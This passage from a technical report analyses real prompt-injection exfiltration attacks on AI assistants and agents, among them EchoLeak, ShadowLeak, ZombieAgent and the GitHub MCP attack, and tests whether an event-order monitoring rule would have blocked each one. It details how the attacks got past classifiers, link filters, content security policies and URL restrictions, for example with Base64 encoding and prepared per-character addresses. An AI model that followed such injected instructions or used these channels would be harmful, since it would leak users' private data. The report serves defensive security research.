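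Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is the nearest product to an automaton that starts in the "secret read" state, because its restrictions apply before ChatGPT reads any secret. OpenAI launched it for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode turns off images in responses and several features that connect to outside services, and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. Users can still upload pictures and generate new ones. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that data may still leak and says that personal users can switch the protection off for a single chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports one such gap in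 ChatGPT's web-page preview. OpenAI closed the gap on 18 September.

### Image leaks in 2026

Researchers were still reporting image leaks three years after the first cases. Checkmarx showed Microsoft's Copilot Chat leaking an access key from a developer's environment through an image. On 4 November 2025, Microsoft declined to classify this as a vulnerability because the attack required several unusual user actions and did not work reliably everywhere. On 1 December 2025, PromptArmor reported a leak in HuggingChat, a site for chatting with openly available models. In PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, a user uploads a financial file and adds a page of customer reviews, and an instruction in the reviews makes the model send out the figures through a one-pixel image. PromptArmor published the attack after Hugging Face did not respond.

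In July 2026 OpenAI published a record of the flaw in its Codex desktop app for macOS (MITRE, *CVE-2026-14898*, 2026). Codex began as a coding agent and can now connect to mail and other services. According to *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the app automatically loaded remote images from the model's responses, so an instruction in a tool result could make it send out sensitive data. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* demonstrated an attack in which one malicious email made Codex leak the full contents of others. The emails reach Codex through a connected tool, so a monitor could record the read. The narrow reading of the rule would still miss the send, which happens when the app loads the image. Lockdown Mode would not help either, because it does not affect Codex's network access.

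PromptArmor also found in 2026 that Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's office software, displays Markdown images from the model's output. The main attack in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* uses page visits, but the report lists images as another way to leak data. PromptArmor notified Atlassian on 23 May, and Rovo was still vulnerable when the report appeared more than two months later.

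The Hacker News (2026) reported a milder leak in May, in which ChatGPT automatically loaded images from a page it had just summarized. The requests revealed the user's internet address and browser details to the owner of the image server, much as an ordinary visit to a web page does. If the user had already typed something private, the wide reading would block these images too, even though their addresses could be fixed in advance and need not depend on anything in the chat.

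## Would it have stopped leaks from assistants that search company data?

In most of the image leaks, the secret was the conversation itself. Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions from a company's own messages and files, so any question can bring secrets from across the company into the context. An attacker who gets one message into the same search results may be able to make the assistant leak those secrets.

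### How retrieval fills the context

Suppose an employee, Dana, asks such an assistant what the company agreed with a new supplier. The program around the model searches the mail and files that Dana is allowed to open, picks the passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model starts writing only after these steps. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to Microsoft, Copilot works in the same order, first searching the user's emails, chats and documents and then sending the model a prompt that contains the results. Slack also puts all the necessary context into each request, so that the model retains nothing afterwards.

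The results can mix a confidential contract with a stranger's email that mentions suppliers. Both products limit the search to what the user has permission to see, which stops Dana from reading a colleague's private files. This limit doesn't keep out the stranger's email, because Dana has permission to read it.

When Dana's assistant opened the tax file, the model made a tool call that the monitor could check. With retrieval, the product reads the data before the model produces any output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* divides an agent's run into model queries, tool calls and a final reply to the user. An assistant that answers from retrieved text can go straight from the query to the reply, so a trace of its tool calls would be empty. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that monitoring the order of events adds value only when the trace contains a trustworthy history.

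The assistant's reply can also leak data. The same paper on information flow assumes that an adversary cannot directly observe the model's responses, only the effects of some tool calls. Slack's engineers similarly wrote that only the person who invokes Slack AI can see its output. That is true of the text on the screen, but a link or an image can still carry part of the reply outside.

### Slack AI

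PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024 in which the secret is an API key, a password that lets one program use another. The attacker has an account in the same Slack workspace as the victim but no access to the channel that holds the key.

1. A developer posts the key in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts an instruction there. The message mentions the service that the key belongs to, so a search for the key will find it.
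3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns both messages, and they enter the same context.
4. Slack AI follows the instruction. Instead of the key, it shows an error message with a link for logging in again, and the link's address contains the key.
5. The developer clicks the link, and the key appears in the logs of the attacker's server.

The developer doesn't have to join or open the attacker's channel, because Slack AI searches every public channel in the workspace. The attack is also hard to trace. Slack AI's answer cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI answered a question about a colleague's messages with a phishing link that carried no private data, but it cited the attacker's channel. Citations are therefore less reliable than a record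 of what the search returned.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August, the day Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which any member of the workspace can search, and that this was "intended behavior". The reply fairly described how the attacker's message got into the results, but it didn't address the key, which came from a private channel. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

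PromptArmor published its report on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) described the flaw as a way for someone with an account in the workspace to phish other users for certain data in "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data, but did not explain what the patch changed. PromptArmor suspected that the new file search would remove the attacker's need for an account, because an employee might download a PDF with a hidden instruction and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had done its testing before Slack added file search and did not try this.

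### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker needed no account and only had to email an employee from any address. Aim named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own description of it.

"Zero-click" means that the victim only has to use Copilot normally, though they still have to ask it something that makes it retrieve the planted email. In Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks about a subject that the email mentions, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

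The attacker can make this more likely. Many retrieval systems turn each passage of text into a point in an abstract space and return the passages whose points lie closest to the question's. A long email that the system splits into passages has many points, so the system will retrieve it for more questions than a short email with only one. Aim wrote a long email in which each section was headed as a guide to a common topic, such as starting a new job or taking leave, and contained the same instructions. Aim was guessing how Copilot's search worked, because Microsoft has not published the details, but Copilot did retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics.

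Microsoft had put several defenses between such an email and a leak. The attack got past them one at a time.

| Defense | What it should do | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | keep planted instructions away from the model | the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | delete outside links before the user can click them | the filter missed a Markdown style that puts the address on a separate line |
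| Image removal | delete outside images before the browser requests them | the filter missed the same style for images |
| Content security policy | let the browser load images only from approved domains | the image address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server |
| Source references | show the user which documents the answer used | the email told its recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

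Once Aim got past the link filter, it had a working attack that needed one click, much like the one on Slack AI. Using images removed the need for a click, but the content security policy blocked them. Aim first got around the policy with a feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and files, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then used the Teams service, which required no invitation.

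The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the victim's mail, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. It could also leak data that Copilot preloads into a conversation, such as the names of the user and the organization. The attacker didn't need to know what was there, because the email contained a request for the most sensitive item.

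Microsoft took about five months to deal with the flaw. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss recalls in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May, and Aim published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted them.

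### What each reading would block

Under the narrow reading, no event in either attack has a label. No tool call counts as a read because the product itself retrieves the secret, and none counts as a send because the model is answering its own user. The automaton therefore stays in "no secret read" while the data leaks.

The wide reading counts the retrieval as a read. Retrieval comes before the answer, so the automaton is in its second state before the model writes anything, and the monitor must forbid every outside link and image in the answer. This would have stopped the Slack AI attack at step 4, just before the link appeared. It would also have stopped EchoLeak at the image and the one-click version at the link.

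The ban would apply to almost every answer. A channel that Slack calls public is open to the whole workspace but not to outsiders, so even an answer that draws only on public channels would trigger the ban. The names preloaded into Copilot would trigger it even if the search returned nothing. As with ChatGPT's saved memories, the order of events would no longer matter, because the assistant would nearly always have read a secret before it answered. If Dana asked for the supplier's web address, which a colleague posted last week, the assistant could not reply with a link.

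Microsoft already had something close to this ban. Its filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers whether or not Copilot had read a secret, but EchoLeak succeeded because the filter missed some of those links. A monitor that used the same filter to enforce the no-send rule would have correctly detected that Copilot had read private data but missed the send. For these assistants, the hard part of the rule is meeting Schneider's requirement to cover every way of sending.

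The monitor could have the application show answers as plain text, so that no style of link could get past it, but users would lose the links to internal documents that help them check an answer. Allowing only internal links wouldn't be simple, because a domain name doesn't always show who controls a page. The SharePoint version of EchoLeak used a site that belonged to the attacker but had an address under the same Microsoft domain as the victim's company sites.

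Reddy and Gujral compare eight possible defenses against EchoLeak. In their table, the four that stop the final leak are a strict content security policy, a list of allowed addresses, an image proxy that accepts only signed addresses, and human review. They worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so the comparison is theoretical. They probably overrate the signed proxy, because CamoLeak sent data out through GitHub's signed proxy.

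### Labels that name the permitted readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also describes a finer label than "secret". Each label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and anything that combines several pieces gets the intersection of their lists. In the Slack AI case, only the developer may read the key, while everyone in the workspace may read the attacker's message. The intersection contains only the developer, so the assistant may show its answer to the developer but may not send any of it to an outside server.

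With ordinary company documents, such labels would allow more than the no-send rule does. If Dana and a colleague both have permission to read a contract, the labels would let the assistant send the colleague a summary of it. The no-send rule would block that message because the assistant had read something private. The monitor would need to know who is allowed to read each document, but Slack and Microsoft already use this information in their search tools.

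Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, apply a similar idea before the model sees anything. They argue that an assistant should use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. When Dana asks for help with a reply to a supplier, the assistant would retrieve only documents that the supplier may also read, so the send would not need to be blocked. This is easy to apply to a reply because the recipient is known. It would help against EchoLeak only if the sender of every retrieved email counted as part of the interaction. Copilot would then be unable to combine a stranger's email with an internal file.

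### Can a monitor govern a click?

In the Slack AI attack, the key leaks when the developer clicks a link in their browser. The agent has finished by then, so a monitor that follows only the agent has no further event to block.

The monitor can still refuse to show the link. Under the wide reading, it counts showing an outside link as sending, even though no data leaves unless the user follows the link. This reading is reasonable because showing the link is the last step the monitor controls, but it stretches the meaning of "send" from transmitting data to giving someone else the means to transmit it.

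Alternatively, the application could route each click through its own check. The monitor could then act on the actual send and ignore unclicked links. This would do little to improve the no-send rule, which would block every click on an outside link once the assistant had read company data, leaving the user with links that don't work. The application could ask for confirmation instead of blocking the click, but the developer in PromptArmor's demonstration believed the link led to a login page and might well confirm.

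A more permissive check would allow a link only if it appears word for word in a retrieved document. This would stop the Slack AI attack, because the address containing the key appeared in no document. However, an attacker could prepare the addresses in advance, as in CamoLeak. For example, they could plant two finished links and an instruction to show the first if the company plans layoffs and the second if it doesn't. The no-send rule would block both links, but this check would allow them, and one click would tell the attacker whether layoffs are planned.

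Vendors disagree about how serious a risk such links pose. Microsoft (2025) lists clickable links as a way to steal data, alongside images, tool calls and covert channels, and reports that it blocks some untrusted links. Google removes links to sites it already knows are malicious, but Checkmarx points out that an attacker can register a new domain. When Checkmarx reported the leak in Gemini, Google replied that it was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

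A user can also complete a send without clicking a link. Copilot in Outlook drafts emails, but the user must approve and send them. Microsoft considers this kind of approval inconvenient but potentially very effective against data theft. Bhatt and colleagues, also at Microsoft, describe how it can fail. Bob emails Alice a message with hidden instructions, and Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves documents that Bob is not allowed to read and encodes some of their contents in innocent-looking sentences. Alice reviews the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob decodes the secret.

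Neither reading of the rule stops this leak. The assistant never sends anything, and a plain-text draft that only Alice sees has no label under the wide reading. The monitor could block the leak only by controlling Alice's send button and refusing any draft that the assistant wrote after reading her private documents, which would defeat the purpose of a drafting tool. The access check that Bhatt and colleagues propose stops the leak by preventing the assistant from retrieving the documents.

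### SearchLeak, a year after EchoLeak

Varonis published SearchLeak, the image leak from Copilot's search function, on 15 June 2026, a year after Aim published EchoLeak. Varonis warned that, besides email titles, the attack could reach calendar entries and any SharePoint or OneDrive file the victim had permission to open.

This attack also needs a click, but unlike the click that completes the theft in the Slack AI attack, this one comes at the start, when the victim opens the Microsoft link that contains the attacker's instruction. At that point Copilot has read nothing private for this request and the link contains no secret, so a monitor that checked clicks for stolen data would let this one through.

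In SearchLeak the attacker instructs Copilot to search the mailbox, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's question triggers the search. If Copilot records SearchLeak's search as a tool call, it counts as a read even under the narrow reading of the rule, and the automaton moves to its second state. The narrow reading still wouldn't stop the leak, because it doesn't label the image a "send". The wide reading would stop it if the monitor removed the image before the browser could request it.

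EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited similar weaknesses in the controls on outgoing data. Microsoft's filter missed one style of link in EchoLeak, and its safeguard took effect too late in SearchLeak. Both attacks sent the data through an approved Microsoft service, Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak. Ravia's report had included Copilot's list of approved image domains, which already contained Bing in 2025. Blocking only the relay used in one attack leaves the others available.

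Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of SearchLeak, rates the flaw critical, lists no known exploitation, and describes it as fully mitigated by 4 June, before Varonis published its report. Varonis found another Copilot flaw that could be exploited once a user clicked a legitimate-looking link, its third such finding that year. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, the company reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

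## Would it have stopped agents that leak by opening web pages?

In the attacks on Slack AI and Copilot, the user's browser sent the data by following a link or loading an image. An agent that can browse the web can request the attacker's page itself. Such a leak is easier to monitor, because the read and the send can both appear as tool calls in the agent's trace. Two well-documented attacks on ChatGPT, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, worked this way. The rule would have stopped both if whoever labeled the tools had counted opening a page as a send.

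### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and other sources, then writes a report. Users can connect it to services such as Gmail so that the report also draws on their email. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how the company's researchers made Deep Research leak the contents of a connected mailbox.

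1. The attacker sends the victim an email about a company restructuring. Hidden text in the email, for example in white letters on a white background, instructs the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and look the employee up on an outside site.
2. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
3. The agent reads the mailbox, which holds the attacker's email and a genuine one from human resources with the employee's details.
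4. The agent encodes the details, adds them to the web address of the attacker's site and opens the page.

The attacker can then read the details in the site's logs. The victim approves nothing and sees nothing unusual on the screen. The victim's employer can't detect the request on the company network because it comes from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would have to run the monitor itself.

Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused a direct request to send personal data, and it treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware then questioned the agent, read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and learned that the agent had a tool for opening pages directly. Naming this tool in the email sometimes worked. Telling the agent to retry after failures worked more often, but the agent still left out the personal data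 in some runs.

The researchers finally succeeded by having the agent first encode the data in Base64, supposedly to keep it secure. Base64 rewrites data in 64 common characters, and anyone can reverse it without a key. Radware inferred from the agent's behavior that the model encoded the details before passing the request to the software that runs its tools, so that software received only a harmless-looking string. A stricter check could decode Base64, but an attacker could then choose a different code.

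Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same text as the one Radware published and reports a 50% success rate for the same user request. The two figures may refer to different variants of the email, since Radware describes the published one as one of several that worked. The success rate doesn't affect whether the rule would have stopped the leak, because the rule only has to work in runs where the agent tries to send the data.

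Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

### Is opening a page a read or a send?

| Event | Tool call? | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the mailbox | yes | read | read |
| 2. The agent opens the attacker's page, with the encoded details in the web address | yes | no label | send |

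Event 1 moves the automaton to "secret read" under both readings of the rule. The narrow reading then allows event 2, because a page-opening tool is meant to fetch information. The wide reading blocks event 2 before any data leaves. The monitor doesn't have to decode the string, assess the site or recognize the email as malicious. According to OpenAI, filters that try to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss emails like this one, because the task is as hard as detecting a lie.

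The wide reading is easier to apply here than it was with chat images and company search, because the monitor doesn't have to control what the application displays or receive reports of automatic retrieval. It only needs one more label, marking the opening of a web page as a send. Vendors already recognize that opening pages can be dangerous. OpenAI includes following a link among the actions that can become dangerous when an agent has read untrusted content. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, warns of exfiltration if Claude can fetch pages while it handles both untrusted input and sensitive data.

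The monitor must also refuse every attempt, because Radware's email blamed failures on the internet connection and asked the agent to keep trying.

With this label, the rule would forbid every page visit after the agent first reads the mailbox, but people use Deep Research partly to combine their own mail with information from the web.

### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add private data to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this restriction. Radware reported the workaround on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

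The attacker again emails the victim and waits for them to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. This time the email lists complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT finds a secret in the inbox, converts it to lower case and opens the matching address for each character. To leak the name "Dana", it would open the pages for d, a, n and a. CamoLeak used prepared image addresses in much the same way, but here the agent requests the pages with its own browsing tool.

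Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also prepared addresses that each identify a character and its position in the secret. The attacker can then put the characters in order afterwards. This takes 36 addresses for each position, 26 for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of ten characters needs 360, not counting those for spaces.

Checking the content of these addresses finds nothing, because the attacker wrote them all before learning the secret. The data leaks through the choice of which address to open. With 37 possible characters, each choice can reveal up to about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). OpenAI's restriction didn't stop the leak either, because ChatGPT opened every address exactly as it appeared in the email.

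The order rule ignores the content of the address and where it came from. Under the wide reading, the monitor blocks the first page visit after ChatGPT reads the mailbox, so the attacker doesn't get even one character. Under the narrow reading, none of the visits is labeled a send, so the whole secret leaks. A compromise that labels a visit as a send only if the agent wrote the address itself would have stopped ShadowLeak but not ZombieAgent.

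Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT collects email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaks them, and the attacker's server then sends the malicious email to each address. A monitor on the victim's agent can't control that server, but blocking the first page visit also stops the attack from spreading through that victim, because the server never receives the addresses.

### A chain of links in Claude

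*The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) reports a related attack on Anthropic's assistant Claude. It describes Claude's page-fetching tool as "designed to be read-only", and a developer following the narrow reading might label it the same way. The tool accepted a web address only if it appeared in the user's message, in search results or as a link on a page Claude had already fetched.

Paul built a site whose first page linked to a page for each letter. Every page then linked to pages that added one more letter, so Claude could spell any word by following links. The site presented this as a security check in which AI assistants had to identify their users. Claude leaked the user's name, employer and home town.

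The last web address in such a chain contains the whole word, unlike the addresses in ZombieAgent, so a search for private text could have caught it. The tool checked only where the address came from, which was a link on a page Claude had fetched.

Claude had the user's details because Anthropic's software adds a summary of earlier conversations to every new one. Under the wide reading, this automatic loading counts as a read, so the monitor would have blocked Claude's first visit to the site or to any other site, as with ChatGPT's saved history. Under the narrow reading, the monitor would not have stopped the leak.

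Anthropic's fix was more selective. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, the company stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. Claude can still open a search result after reading something private, but being unable to follow links from one page to the next is a considerable loss for a research tool.

### OpenAI's later limits on opening pages

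In January 2026 OpenAI explained that ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image only if its address is already public. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index of public addresses, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, the system either directs the agent to another site or warns the user and asks for a decision.

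ShadowLeak would fail this test because no crawler would have found an address containing the employee's encoded details. ZombieAgent could still pass if the attacker got the prepared pages indexed first. Embrace The Red notes that the owner of a large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit. An attacker could also assign meanings to thousands of pages. A visit to one of N pages can convey up to log₂ N bits, so 1,024 pages would give 10 bits per visit, or almost two letters or digits.

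Preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, as Embrace The Red suggests, would make this attack harder but wouldn't rule it out. With one page per letter, spelling "Dana" requires opening the page for "a" twice. Radware's numbered addresses avoid the repeat by using different addresses for the "a" in second place and the "a" in fourth place, though the attacker then needs more indexed pages. The no-send rule would block the visits however many pages the attacker had prepared.

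OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research. Opening a stored copy sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, so the site's owner can't observe it, and it doesn't count as a send even under the wide reading. An agent restricted to stored pages could still read the web after reading the user's mail, and neither ShadowLeak nor ZombieAgent would get data out through the browsing tool. Some pages would be out of date or missing.

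Restricting the browsing tool doesn't restrict pages that the application opens by other means. OpenAI fixed a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in September 2026. According to The Hacker News, a web page previewed inside ChatGPT could open a popup window that escaped the preview's restrictions, and an attacker could use the popup to steal chat messages. A monitor that received only calls to the browsing tool would have missed the popup's request.

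### A product rule that worked in one direction

When Radware developed ZombieAgent, ChatGPT already had an event-order rule of its own. It concerned ChatGPT's saved memories and its connectors, which link it to outside services such as Gmail. According to Radware, once a chat had used a connector, it could no longer use memory. In the notation of the no-send rule, this is

G(connector → G ¬memory)

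ChatGPT's restriction resembles the "no send after reading a secret" rule, with connector use in place of reading a secret and memory use in place of sending. Radware thought the restriction was meant to stop attackers from gaining a lasting hold on ChatGPT. Without it, an instruction in an email could be saved to memory and affect every later chat.

The formula forbids a chat from using a connector and then memory, but it allows the reverse order. Radware's attack used the reverse order.

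1. The victim gives ChatGPT a file with hidden instructions. The chat hasn't used a connector, so ChatGPT can still write to memory. It saves two standing instructions, one to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and the other to save any sensitive information that the user shares.
2. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads its memory first. It then uses the Gmail connector to open the attacker's email.
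3. ChatGPT follows the instructions in the email and leaks data through the prepared web addresses. Only then does it answer the user.

A second restriction prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they were stored in memory. It didn't stop this attack, because the addresses were in the email.

OpenAI could have closed the gap by adding the opposite rule, G(memory → G ¬connector). A chat could then have used memory or connectors, but not both. Since ChatGPT may load memories before the user's first message, many users would have had to turn memory off to use Gmail. This may be why OpenAI restricted only one direction.

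Under the wide reading, the no-send rule would have blocked the leak at step 3, when ChatGPT tried to open the first page. But the standing instructions would have stayed in memory, and ChatGPT would have tried again after the user's next message. These instructions can also do harm even if ChatGPT sends nothing. Radware showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT give dangerous advice by changing a user's stored medical history.

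OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* now describes a narrower restriction. Using some apps or sensitive sources can prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories, but it may still use relevant existing ones. ChatGPT could therefore still read a memory and then use a connector. The same page says that some connected sources restrict access to the outside web, but doesn't explain how. If that restriction begins when ChatGPT reads the source, it is the no-send rule for web access, applied to selected sources.

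### Secrets that wait for the next session

The no-send rule also allows any number of sends before the agent reads a secret. This is safe within a single session, since an agent can't leak something it hasn't read yet. It isn't safe if the agent has memory that persists between sessions, because that memory may already contain a secret from an earlier one.

The second standing instruction in ZombieAgent creates the same gap as Dana's notes file, which the assistant wrote on Monday and mailed on Tuesday. ChatGPT saves figures that Dana types in one chat and can leak them through the attacker's pages in the next. If the monitor's state is reset between chats and loading memory doesn't count as a read, the read appears only in the first trace and the send only in the second. Each trace satisfies G(readSecret → G ¬send), but the two joined together violate it, as does any trace with a read followed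 by a trace with a send.

The simplest fix is for the monitor never to reset its one bit, but then Dana's assistant could never send anything again after reading its first secret. Counting saved memories as reading a secret at the start of every chat has much the same effect.

A more practical fix is to treat saving to memory as a send and block it once the agent has read a secret. The monitor can then safely reset between sessions, as long as the secret can't reach the next session another way. OpenAI's restriction on connectors did roughly this for Dana's mail, which was the right approach for keeping mailbox contents out of later chats. But it didn't cover what Dana typed, which is what the second standing instruction collected.

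The system could instead keep a "secret" label on each saved item, as Flowsh does with files, and change the automaton's state only when a chat loads a labeled item. This would keep the agent more useful, but labeling is difficult when the memory is a summary that mixes many sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes such a summary, which ChatGPT updates continually. Memory can draw on past chats, files and, for some users, connected apps such as Gmail. Private information can therefore move from one session to another without any attack.

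OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also, by design, put remembered details such as the user's location or diet into a web search to improve it. The wide reading of the rule would forbid that search, although many users would presumably want it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a guideline for limiting what agents can do, also applies within a session and treats a new session as one with a fresh context window. Restarting protects a secret only if the new context contains none of the old data. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to this, since they never create or update memories and the user can choose at the start not to use existing ones. A monitor could reasonably start a temporary chat with existing memories turned off in the "no secret read" state, as long as the user adds nothing private.

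Lockdown Mode doesn't provide the same separation, because it doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works. ChatGPT could save a private detail during a protected chat and use it later in a chat where the user had turned the protection off.

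## Would it have stopped coding agents that leak through trusted tool servers?

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent needed a web server that the attacker controlled. A coding agent can leak data without one, by writing the data somewhere that the developer already uses and the attacker can read. Two demonstrations from 2025 leaked data this way, one to a public GitHub project and the other to a customer-support ticket. The rule would have stopped both leaks, but only if each call was labeled according to what it read and where it wrote.

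### The GitHub attack, call by call

GitHub keeps software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue". GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files, and propose changes through pull requests. The server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories.

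Invariant Labs published an attack on this arrangement on 26 May 2025. In the demonstration, the user had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. The agent was Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop.

1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository. It asks for a section about the project's author in the README, the page that introduces a repository, and for a list of the author's other repositories.
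2. The user asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude lists the issues in the public repository and reads the attacker's.
4. Claude reads the user's private repositories.
5. Claude opens a pull request in the public repository that adds what it found to the README.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The data leaked whether or not the user accepted the change, because anyone can see a pull request in a public repository.

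Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. Unlike attacks that rely on a malicious MCP server, it can happen even when every tool involved is trustworthy. GitHub's server worked as designed at every step, and Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server. Willison had worried about people combining several servers that together gave an attacker everything needed for a leak, and found that GitHub's server provided all of it on its own.

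A rule about the order of actions suits this case well, because developers routinely ask agents both to read private code and to open public pull requests.

Claude Desktop's confirmation prompts gave the user a chance to stop the attack at the private read and again at the pull request. A user who had chosen "Always Allow" would have lost both chances. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes approving prompts without reading them as confirmation fatigue, and notes that a prompt protects only a user who checks all the details of the action. The details are easy to miss here because the call that reads a private README differs from a harmless one mainly in the repository's name, and the salary is one figure in a longer text.

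Invariant Labs chose Claude 4 Opus because it was a recent model with extensive safety training, and found that a fairly simple injection still worked. Many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the attack. The report includes no success rate.

### Labels by repository

Under the narrow reading, the no-send rule stops this attack if the labels distinguish private from public repositories. Step 3 then has no label, and step 4 moves the automaton to "secret read". The monitor blocks step 5 because a pull request in a public repository is meant to publish something.

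GitHub records which repositories are private, and about a year after the attack its MCP server could pass that information on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how Microsoft and GitHub extended the server to label its results. The server labels files and issues from a public repository "public" and "untrusted", and those from a private one "private" and "trusted".

Such a label arrives with the data, which is too late to prevent the read but early enough for the no-send rule, because that rule acts only when the agent tries to send something. Labels on results also work for calls that don't name a repository, such as a search across everything the user can open, which could reveal private repositories' names. Those names were part of this leak. However, developers have to switch the labels on, and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, supports them only experimentally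 and for some tools.

The monitor also has to label the right calls as sends. A pull request proposes changes that the agent has already saved to a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and a branch in a public repository is itself public. Invariant Labs' report shows the saved change that contained the private data. A monitor that labeled only the opening of a pull request as a send could block that call and still leave the salary readable in the branch. Saving a file to a public repository should count as a send even under the narrow reading, because it publishes the file. Posting issues and comments should count too. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security of its automated agents, includes both among the public places where a hijacked agent could put secrets.

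### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a different rule, "You can access only one repo per session." Its policy reports a violation when two calls in the same session, one after the other, act on repositories with different names or owners. It compares owners as well as names because two people can each have a repository with the same name.

This is also an event-order rule. For every repository r, it requires

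G(use(r) → G ¬useOther(r))

where use(r) is true of a call that reads or writes r, and useOther(r) is true of a call that reads or writes any other repository. The monitor has to remember the name of the first repository instead of a single bit. In return, nobody has to decide which repositories are secret or which calls are sends.

The two rules intervene at different points in the attack.

| Event | No send after reading a secret | One repository per session |
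|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the issues in the public repository | allowed | allowed, and the session is now limited to this repository |
| Claude reads a private repository | allowed, state becomes "secret read" | blocked |
| Claude publishes the data in the public repository | blocked | allowed, but Claude has nothing private to publish |

The one-repository rule is safer because it blocks the agent before it reads the salary. The salary never enters the model's context, so it can't leak later through an image, a web address or another server's mail tool. The no-send rule lets the agent read the salary and then depends on the monitor to catch every attempt to send it.

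However, the rules permit different kinds of work. The table compares the one-repository rule with two versions of the no-send rule. Both versions count an email as a send. The strict version also counts every write to GitHub, while the looser version counts only writes to public repositories.

| Task | No-send rule, strict | No-send rule, looser | One repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private repository, then open a pull request in it | blocked | allowed | allowed |
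| Read two public repositories, then comment in one | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Read a public repository and a private one, then change the private one | blocked | allowed | blocked |
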